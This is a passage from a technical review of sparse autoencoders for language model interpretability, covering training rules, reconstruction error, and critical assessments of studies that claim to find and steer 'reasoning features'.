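The offset of −1 in the ReLU row comes from the penalty. With λ = 2, lowering the "Stevie Wonder" code from 3 to 2 reduces the penalty by 2 and adds only 1 to the squared error. The total loss is 2.25 + 2 × 5 = 12.25, compared with 15 for the codes 3, 4 and 0.5, which reconstruct the vector exactly. The penalty removes the weak "song" feature, as intended, but also makes the codes for the two strong features too small. The penalty works only if every direction has length 1, since training could otherwise shrink the codes and lengthen the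 directions without changing the reconstruction.

The other two rules, TopK and JumpReLU, avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the k highest scores at full strength, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. JumpReLU keeps every score above a threshold learned for each feature, and its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their codes. The two rules can give different results when a vector contains fewer than k features. For (3, 0.2, 0.5), TopK with k = 2 would keep "song" at 0.5 because it has to keep two scores, while JumpReLU would keep only "Stevie Wonder". With JumpReLU, however, researchers can't directly set the number of active features, so they have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

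*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a compromise that several newer SAEs use. During training, the SAE keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n activations, so some activations can have more than k features and others fewer. After training, it uses one fixed threshold so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

In large dictionaries, many features also die, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead features to help reconstruct what the live ones miss.

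### How a feature gets its label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered directions, called features, without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude the 25 strongest examples for each feature.

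Such labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well under a method that mostly rewards covering the cases where the feature is active, even though the feature is inactive on most other uses of the word. A fair test must therefore also check whether the feature stays off in texts that fit the label. A feature labeled "Stevie Wonder" needs this check before anyone treats it as representing a bridge entity, because it might respond only to lists of his albums.

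Even if a label passes its test, that doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which some SAEs' directions had barely moved from their random starting points, yet these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the example above, the TopK error of 0.25 is about 1% of the vector's squared length. Real SAEs have much larger errors. Der and colleagues trained an ordinary token-level SAE with 32,768 features, 128 of them active at a time, on the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the SAE's error was 16%.

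Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but apparently only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results in which one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and a second part doesn't. With 128 active features, the second part is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln 128), or about 18% of the variance. This extrapolates far beyond any dictionary they trained, but it suggests that part of the activations isn't a sum of a few fixed directions. Gao and colleagues mention that this part could be unstructured noise, in which case losing it might do no harm.

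To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction during a run and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the share of the loss recovered,

(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss),

where "zeros" means deleting the activation altogether. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovers 98.2% on this measure. But deleting the whole residual stream at one layer is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. By another comparison, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

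Leask and colleagues report similar scores for GPT-2 Small. A dictionary of 768 features recovers 91.5% of the loss and one of 98,304 features recovers 98.0%, so a dictionary 128 times larger still leaves a gap, even on a measure where high scores are very easy to get. The absence of a "Stevie Wonder" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't identified him, because the SAE may have failed to reconstruct the part of the activations that represents him.

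### Features that split and merge

A bigger dictionary also changes which features an SAE learns. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, while a larger one has separate features for the letters, the digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues tested whether features only split like this, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B, and found that they also merge. This gives researchers less reason to hope that a large enough SAE would reach the smallest meaningful units.

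The worked example shows how merging features can lower the loss. Suppose a fifth feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which combines "Stevie Wonder" and "mother". Its score is 5, which the penalty lowers to 4. Used alone, it gives the reconstruction (2.4, 3.2, 0), with an error of 1.25 and a total loss of 1.25 + 2 × 4 = 9.25. The two separate features give a loss of 12.25, so training favors a single "Stevie Wonder's mother" feature if the pair occurs often enough. This can seriously affect how someone interprets a two-hop question, because the same activation appears as an entity and a relation that the model still has to combine in the small dictionary, but as what looks like a finished combination in the large one.

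Leask and colleagues compared SAEs by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now included twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the similarity between feature directions as a guide. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of these features was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that feature was active.

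To split merged features, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, with about four of its 2,304 features active for each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so this list probably leaves out some of what the "Einstein" direction represents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general and that researchers should try several for each task.

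### Comparisons with simpler tools

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a plain probe instead of using an SAE. The probe is trained on labels for that concept and can use every number in the activation, while an SAE feature is learned without labels and can't use anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and found the single SAE feature that best predicted each one. These features did substantially better than the best single entries of the residual stream. However, single entries are a weak baseline, because under the linear representation hypothesis concepts should seldom line up with them. A probe on the whole vector would be a much stronger baseline.

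At least one steering benchmark, AxBench (2025), found that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", in the words of its title. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench for its own steering method. The main advantage of an SAE is that it can suggest concepts before anyone has labelled examples of them.

### Why single tokens fit reasoning steps poorly

All the SAEs described so far encode one token at a time. A written step such as "The singer is Stevie Wonder, so I need his mother's name" covers about a dozen tokens. An SAE with 128 active features per token encodes it as about 1,500 active features, none of which represents the whole step. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues count about 128,000 active features across four layers.

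Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls many of these features "boring", because they respond to syntax or to the particular words that express a decision. The training objective encourages this. To rebuild the vector at "his", an SAE has to capture the word itself, its grammatical role and what is likely to come next, which all compete with the reasoning for the same 128 places. Token-level features may also miss a step that uses unusual wording, since a feature that responds to the word "wait" won't activate on a change of plan expressed without it.

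Researchers have tried three ways to apply SAEs to whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. They use one token to represent the whole sentence, average over a longer stretch of text, or train an SAE on what a step adds to the text before it.

### One token for a whole sentence

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the simplest option. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out long chains of thought, answer 500 mathematics questions. They split each answer into steps at the line breaks and saved the residual stream at each line-break token. By then the model has read the whole step, so the vector may summarise it. They trained a standard SAE with 2,048 features to reconstruct these vectors under a sparsity penalty.

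GPT-5 then sorted the steps into reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) and everything else. The directions of the features most active on reflection and on backtracking lay close together. Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions specific to reflection, then removed or amplified the component along this average at the end of every step. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the number of reflection steps was 90.5 without the intervention, 58.6 with the strongest suppression and 166.9 with the strongest amplification. The same directions also worked on science and logic questions, although the SAE was trained only on mathematics.

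They also looked for a behaviour that is hard to define with keywords, by searching for the combination of SAE directions that made the model's next-token predictions most certain. Adding this combination while the model was reasoning reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, and the model got one more answer wrong out of 30.

These interventions change how the model writes. But the directions came from the last layer, and the model chooses the first word of the next step at the line break. Suppressing openings such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" could therefore produce much of the effect without changing any earlier decision to check the work. The labels don't rule this out, because keyword matching agreed with the language models' labels on more than 85% of steps. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run a token-level SAE on the same task, so it isn't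 known whether training only on line breaks helped.

They prove that an SAE recovers the true directions, up to their order and scale, if every activation is a sum of a few weakly overlapping directions plus a little noise. Most of the doubt is about whether that assumption holds. They checked it using the SAE's own directions in place of the true ones, but an SAE that had learned the wrong directions could pass the same check.

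### Averaging over a turn or a passage

The turn-averaged SAE of Der and colleagues uses every token in a message. It takes the mean of the residual stream over one turn of a conversation,

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T,

and reconstructs that mean with the ordinary loss. Whatever stays the same through the turn, such as its topic or tone, survives the averaging, and details that vary from word to word largely cancel. A turn of any length then has about 128 active features.

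The two kinds of SAE are poor substitutes for each other. On averaged vectors, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 10% and the token-level SAE 36%. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an error of 180%, which is worse than the 100% error from returning a vector of zeros. A nested SAE, in which half the dictionary reconstructs the average and the whole dictionary reconstructs the tokens, came close to the better SAE in each case, with errors of 12% on averaged vectors and 17% on single tokens.

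For the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the labels of the features active on 2,000 unseen turns. In one test, it had to pick the matching turn out of ten. In the other, it chose which of two lists of labels better covered a 24-part summary of the turn, with entries such as topic, tone and certainty. To get one list per turn from the token-level SAE, the researchers ranked features by either their strongest activation or their summed activation over all tokens.

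| Features | Correct turn out of ten | Average win rate on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Token-level, strongest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token-level, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% |

Token-level features are thus better for identifying a particular text, and turn-averaged features are better for describing it. The second result depends on the judge, however. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's reply, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, the win rate for turn-averaged features fell to 49%. On a separate measure, the numerical similarity between labels and summary, turn-averaged features scored only slightly higher than summed token-level features, 0.663 to 0.647.

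In one example close to reasoning, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95. A feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" was active in the turn-averaged SAE, while the token-level features had labels about only digits and arithmetic. The feature may have detected the mistake, or it may respond to this type of puzzle, which chatbots in the training data often got wrong. Running the SAE on the same puzzle with the correct answer, 88, would help distinguish these explanations.

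For a chain of thought, the bigger difficulty is that averaging discards order. If the model first identifies the singer and then his mother within one turn, both may appear among the turn's features, but the code doesn't show which came first. Averaging over each step separately would preserve the order between steps. Der and colleagues point out that any span can be averaged, although they trained only on whole turns.

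Wang and colleagues went on to ask what an SAE should predict from an average. They used chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text and activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the chunk's own average, μ_A. Their Cross-Chunk SAE gets the same input but has to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, μ_B, which the model processed separately:

loss = ½(‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖²).

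Only information that the two passages share can help with this, so the exact wording does not help. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both targets. All three versions had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active, and were trained on the same billion tokens of text as two token-level SAEs. One was an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and the other, Temporal, was also trained to keep some of its features similar from one token to the next.

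In a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's had a stable meaning that went beyond surface patterns, about twice BatchTopK's 17.2%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, ranking the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. Wang and colleagues also selected features for backtracking and rewrote passages to remove words like "wait" while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token-level features detected fewer than 5%. On the original passages, Temporal had the highest recall across the types of reasoning tested.

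This is the best-controlled of the comparisons, because the SAEs differ only in span and target. But the model is reading text that somebody else wrote, so a backtracking feature shows that the model represents a change of plan in a passage, not that it changes its own plan this way. Cross-Chunk also seems badly suited to following an argument, because it keeps what two neighbouring passages share and discards what is new in each, which is the part that makes a passage a step.

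### Encoding only what a step adds

The step-level SAE, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, does the opposite. Its encoder is a complete small language model, initialised from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. It reads the earlier text C and the current step s, and its final hidden vector h becomes a code:

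ĥ = ReLU(Wh + b).

A second language model, the decoder, receives C and the code ĥ and has to write out s again. The loss is

−(1/L) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, ĥ, earlier tokens of s) + λ‖ĥ‖₁,

where t₁ to t_L are the tokens of the step. Training raises or lowers λ by 1% at a time to keep the penalty term near a fixed target.

Because the decoder already has the context, the code needs to supply only what the context doesn't. If C ends with "The singer is Stevie Wonder" and the step is "His mother is Lula", repeating the singer's name in the code would make it less sparse without adding information. But the decoder can also recall some facts that aren't in the context. If it can recall Lula, the code has to convey only that the step is about his mother, so her name might be missing from the code even though it is the main result of the step.

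Yang and colleagues tested what the codes contain by training small neural networks to predict properties of each step from them. They did the same with a token-level SAE, using either the codes at the step's last token or a transformer that combined the codes of all the step's tokens. The maths problems in MATH-500 are harder than those in GSM8K. A step "follows from context" if it is logically connected to the earlier text, whether or not it is correct.

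| Input to the predictor | Step correct, GSM8K | Step correct, MATH-500 | Follows from context, MATH-500 | Error in step length, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common or average value) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 29.1 |
| Token-level SAE, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 |
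| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 |

The largest gain, in predicting the length of the step, is the least informative. The decoder has to reproduce the step from the code, so the code must contain the step's length in some form. It must also contain the first word, which the step-level codes also predict far better. The gains in judging whether a step is correct or follows from the context are more interesting because the loss doesn't directly train the codes to represent these properties. These gains are much smaller, though, and on MATH-500 the token-level SAE is still slightly ahead on correctness. GPT-4o-mini labeled both properties on MATH-500, so those scores partly measure agreement with another model.

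The sparse codes also did better than the dense vector h from which the SAE computes them. The Qwen version scored 78.6% with the codes and 72.3% with h when predicting correctness on GSM8K. The codes can't contain any information that isn't in h, so they must make it easier for a small predictor to find. The codes are not very sparse by the usual standard. On average, 29% of the entries are active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, compared with 0.4% in Der and colleagues' SAEs.

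Yang and colleagues tested whether the codes leave out the context by decoding the code of one step after a different context. They had language models rate how independent the resulting text was of the original context, and the average ratings were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. But they also told these judges to give nonsense high scores if it didn't repeat the original context. The test is therefore good evidence that little of the context leaks into the code, but it doesn't show that the code preserves the step.

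Yang and colleagues infer from the probe results that language models have some information about whether a step is correct while they are generating it. The experiment can't support this, because the encoder reads the step after it is complete. The encoder and decoder were also trained further after being copied from Qwen or Llama, so their activations are no longer those of the model that wrote the solution. In one application, the SAE built from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored steps written by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using only the text. Weighting the DeepSeek model's votes by these scores raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. Because the SAE had no access to the larger model's activations, it could assess only the written argument and couldn't detect a hop that the larger model took without writing it down.

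## Whether 'reasoning features' respond to reasoning

An SAE can have 65,000 features, too many to inspect by hand. To find the ones involved in reasoning, researchers usually run the model on written reasoning and on ordinary text, and look for features that are much more active on the reasoning. They then steer or patch the top-ranked features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A common score for ranking the features is Cohen's d,

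d = (mean activation on reasoning − mean activation on ordinary text) / standard deviation.

If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, Cohen's d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But a chain of thought also differs from ordinary text in its wording, because it tends to be in the first person and full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check". A feature that detects only the word "wait" would get a high score, and amplifying it might well make the model write "wait" more often.

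### Features found through hesitant words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately started from such words. Their hypothesis was that "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" mark the moments when a model is reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems, looked for words that were much more frequent in the chains of thought, removed those that are common in books, and kept ten. They then scored each feature of an SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

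ReasonScore = p(near) × H^α − p(elsewhere).

Here p(near) is the feature's share of all feature activation from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after, and p(elsewhere) is its share in the rest of the text. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally, and α is 0.7. Suppose a feature has 0.4% of the activation near these words and 0.1% elsewhere. It scores 0.3% if it responds equally to all ten words, but only 0.07% if it responds equally to just two, because H falls to 0.30. The formula therefore penalises features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects hesitant wording in general would still score well.

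Of 65,536 features, the researchers kept the 200 with the highest scores and judged by hand that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They amplified each of the 46 while the model solved MATH-500 problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened the model's reasoning, on three benchmarks. The table covers four of these ten features and gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers and average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

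| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The paper's headline figures, a 2.2% gain in performance and 20.5% longer reasoning, are both MATH-500 results but come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain with reasoning only about 5% longer, while feature 16778 made reasoning 20.5% longer and raised performance by 0.8 points.

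Longer reasoning could raise accuracy by itself, since each extra token gives the model another forward pass and another chance to correct a mistake. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could therefore raise accuracy without representing reflection. To control for length, researchers could make the unsteered model write equally long answers, for example by inserting "Wait" whenever it is about to stop. But feature 61104 improved accuracy on all three benchmarks with slightly shorter reasoning, so length can't explain its effect.

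The size of the gains is uncertain. Galichin and colleagues chose the features by their MATH-500 scores and then reported results on the same benchmark, which favours features that scored well by chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so feature 61104's 13.4-point gain on it amounts to four problems. Random changes can also raise scores. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) amplified randomly chosen neurons in a small maths model, and its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, a gain of two problems.

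Galichin and colleagues also looked for their 46 features in Llama-3.1-8B, the model before reasoning training. They trained an SAE on that model's activations on ordinary text, then continued training it on reasoning text, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the features were present in either model on ordinary text. On reasoning text, 4% were present in the original model and 51% or 60% in the reasoning model, depending on the order of training.

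This is some evidence against a purely lexical explanation, because the original model read the same hesitant words and its SAE should have learned to detect them. But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning training may have rotated an existing word detector past the 0.7 cut-off. Their method also missed at least 40% of the features in the model those features came from, so "absent" is too strong for the features it failed to find before reasoning training.

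### Moving features from one run to another

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched features between runs instead of amplifying them. They tested the open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The plain prompt contained only the problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt included three other problems with worked solutions before it. They encoded the layer 2 activation at the last token of each prompt as feature codes, replaced some of the plain run's codes with those from the chain-of-thought run, decoded the result, and measured how the log probability of the correct answer changed.

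In the 2.8B model, swapping the two features that differed most between the runs raised the log probability of the answer by more than 2.5 with the smaller of two SAE dictionaries and by more than 3.2 with the larger. A rise of 2.5 makes the answer about 12 times as likely. Swapping more features reduced the gain somewhat. In the 70M model, the swaps didn't help, and with the smaller dictionary they eventually lowered the log probability by about 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces useful internal features only in the larger model. With only two models, it's hard to say at what size the change occurs or whether size alone explains it.

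A control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues chose features at random, the gain in the 2.8B model was often larger than with the top-ranked features. In one example, confidence in the correct answer rose from 1.2 to 4.3. They think the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which a ranking by size misses. Their explanation may be right, but it undermines the usual practice of ranking features and interpreting the top ones.

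A gain from swapping random features could also come from replacing the original activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of it. The paper's set-up section describes the random features as drawn from the whole dictionary, although its results section calls them features activated by the chain-of-thought prompt. If they were drawn from the whole dictionary, swapping two or even twenty would usually change almost nothing, because the smaller dictionary for the 2.8B model has 10,240 features and most features of an SAE are inactive on any given token. Decoding the plain run's own codes with nothing swapped would measure the effect of the reconstruction.

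Even a clean result would be weak evidence about reasoning steps, because at the last token of the prompt the model hasn't written any reasoning. The swapped features may represent the presence of worked solutions before the question, or the kind of answer those solutions end with. Chen and colleagues recognise that their method doesn't follow effects through the reasoning. They also report that features are easier to interpret with the chain-of-thought prompt, but even with that prompt, activations predicted from a feature's label had an average correlation of only 0.056 with the real ones.

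### Suppressing the most active features

If the model needs a feature to reason, suppressing it should damage the reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which normally writes its chain of thought in a marked block before its solution. They ranked features by total activation while the model was reasoning, without subtracting their activation on other text, and suppressed the top three one at a time inside that block.

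| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Mathematical typesetting, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of distinct words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting share the same representations, and that the model compensates for a lost feature by writing more. The numbers fit a simpler explanation, that removing a very strong direction makes the model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit, so it never gets to the boxed answer. The share of distinct words also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. If an output became 5.5 times as long without adding any new words, its share of distinct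 words would fall by 82%.

These measures cover wording, format, length and repetition, but not whether the model reached the correct answer, so they can't show that suppression damaged the reasoning in particular. A useful comparison would be to suppress equally active features unrelated to mathematics. If the model then looped in the same way, the looping would probably reflect the size of the intervention more than the role of these three features.

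### Three inserted words are often enough

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, made the most direct challenge to this research, at ICML 2026. They begin with an argument about why an SAE might favour cue words over reasoning. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g,

where v is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over m other directions. They assume that the SAE already has all the right directions, so that anything it loses is due to the sparsity penalty.

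That penalty, with weight λ, reduces each code by λ/2 and sets any code smaller than λ/2 to zero. For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5. The cue's code drops from 1 to 0.75. If g covers 100 directions, its typical size along each is only 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25, so almost all of it disappears. In general, the share of g's squared length that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b).

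In this example u is 2.5, and at most 1.4% survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction apart from its cues. If every instance of backtracking shared a direction, the SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the one for "wait". The theorem describes what would happen if reasoning were diffuse, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

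The researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer, text collection and ranking method, using six models in all. In each, they selected up to 100 features that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text. They identified the tokens on which each feature was most active, then inserted three of these tokens, or one or two short phrases, into ordinary 64-token passages. They measured the change in the feature's activation with Cohen's d.

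In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. Other models and ranking methods widen the range to between 43% and 96%. These percentages include features with effects as small as d = 0.2. With 500 passages in each group, even an effect that small would rarely arise by chance, but it doesn't mean that a feature is just a word detector. Only 23% to 66% of features in the main configurations had an effect of 0.8 or more, and in the older Gemma 2 models at most 8% did.

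The mean can also exaggerate the effect of the inserted words. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the mean activation of the selected features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, so inserting a few words raised the mean almost to its level on reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature, insertion produced only about a third of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning. Of the main configurations, this one also had the fewest word-driven features.

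In the same model, the features selected depended heavily on the text used to find them. Depending on the layer, 12 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematical reasoning were also in the top 100 for reasoning about general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists, so most of the selected features seem to respond to something more specific, such as the subject or style of the text.

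### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Some features barely reacted to the inserted words. For these, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detects and write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and it counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, and it counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and then decided whether the feature was genuine.

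Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations, and none of the 126 from the others, as genuine reasoning features, usually after only one or two rounds. One feature was active on a passage about planning an answer, but also on advice that hikers "first need to navigate" a ridge and "then" cross a glacier. Gemini classified it as a detector of statements of purpose followed by words that put actions in order. Another feature was active on a first-person solution to a problem about giving away stickers ("the operation I need to perform is subtraction"), but not on an impersonal version of it. That feature was also active on first-person accounts of tidying a break room.

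Together, the experiments show that a feature can separate reasoning from ordinary text without representing reasoning, even if the separation is large and the feature's strongest examples all look like reasoning. Researchers often treat such evidence as sufficient, but they now need to test the feature with inserted words and paraphrases before claiming that it represents reasoning.

The evidence does not show that these features have nothing to do with reasoning. A plan for crossing a mountain pass connects a goal with the steps needed to reach it, and many people would call that reasoning. The impersonal sticker solution keeps the arithmetic but leaves out the writer's decision to subtract, which a reasoning feature might detect. A word such as "wait" is also evidence that reasoning is under way, so a feature that tracks the model's estimate of whether reasoning is under way should respond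 to the word, even when someone has inserted it artificially.

The test might also reject genuine reasoning features. Running it on a feature already known to track reasoning would help check this, but nobody has one. Passages of 64 tokens leave room for only a step or two, so features that depend on a longer argument may be missing from the list. The models were also reading reasoning from existing datasets, and producing reasoning may use different features.

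Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. A model might represent backtracking with a combination of twenty features that also respond to particular words, and each would fail the test on its own. The model might also encode backtracking nonlinearly, or in a feature that tracks both the cue and the reasoning. Averaging over longer passages may help, since Wang and colleagues' passage-level backtracking feature stayed active on most rewrites without cue words. But to show that it responds to reasoning, the feature would also have to stay inactive on text written in the style of backtracking with no change of plan.

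The challenge applies only indirectly to the features that Galichin and colleagues found. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE and layer, and 59% to 77% of the features they selected responded to inserted words. But they ranked features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so their list may not include the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues studied. Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B. None of the three improved accuracy, and one reduced it from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA Diamond. It is unclear whether the gains that Galichin and colleagues saw depend on the model, the features or the strength of the steering.

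### Choosing features by their effect on the answer

Li and colleagues avoid the comparison between two kinds of text altogether. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), selects features or neurons by whether they help the model reach a good outcome, such as a correct answer. The model first solves a problem several times. Each attempt gets an advantage A, which is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The score of component i adds up its contributions over all the tokens the model wrote:

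IPG(i) = Σ h(t,i) ∫₀¹ A · ∂log P(token t | αh) / ∂h(t,i) dα,

averaged over attempts. Here h(t,i) is the component's activation at token t, and the derivative measures how much a small increase in it would raise the probability of the token that the model wrote. The integral averages this effect as α scales the activations from zero up to their normal strength, because the effect at full strength alone can be misleading.

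Suppose one attempt is correct (A = +1) and another is wrong (A = −1). If a feature makes "wait" more likely by the same amount in both, its contributions cancel and it scores zero. A feature that is active only in the correct attempt, and makes the correct steps more likely there, gets a positive score. Association with reasoning text is therefore no longer enough for a high score. But if the model writes "wait" more often in its correct attempts, a feature for that word can still score well.

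Removing the selected features from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features cut it to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow general instructions, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller loss than removing random features caused. Li and colleagues also amplified the selected features and compared the results with other methods.

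| What the researchers amplified | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| Random neurons | 82.9% | 63.2% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| Features chosen by the method of Galichin and colleagues | 83.3% | 64.0% | 13.3% | 25.8% |
| SAE features chosen by IPG | 84.8% | 66.0% | 20.0% | 35.4% |

IPG scores highest on every benchmark, although it beats random neurons by only one problem on AIME. The features chosen through hesitant words do slightly better than random neurons on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the others, which adds to the doubts about that selection method. IPG can also find useful components before a model has had reasoning training. Neurons it identified in the Qwen model improved a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, raising its MATH-500 score from 60.6% to 63.8%. This suggests that some of the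 relevant components exist before such training. It doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning features are mostly absent at that stage, because neurons and SAE features are different units.

The score remains an approximation. When Li and colleagues removed groups of neurons to measure their effects more directly, about 30% of the top 5% by that measure were also in IPG's top 5%. This is much higher than the 6% for random selection, but the two methods still disagree about most of the top neurons.

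IPG avoids the objection to contrastive feature selection because it selects only features that affect the outcome, but this doesn't establish what those features represent. To label them, Li and colleagues look at the text on which each is most active, as in earlier work, and several of the phrases are familiar. One feature peaks on "first step", another on "Therefore", and another on "the answer" in "Therefore, the answer is 14". A feature that peaks on the multiplication in "25% of 80 is 0.25 * 80 = 20" looks more like part of a calculation, but it might respond to any percentage. Inserted words and paraphrases could test these labels too.

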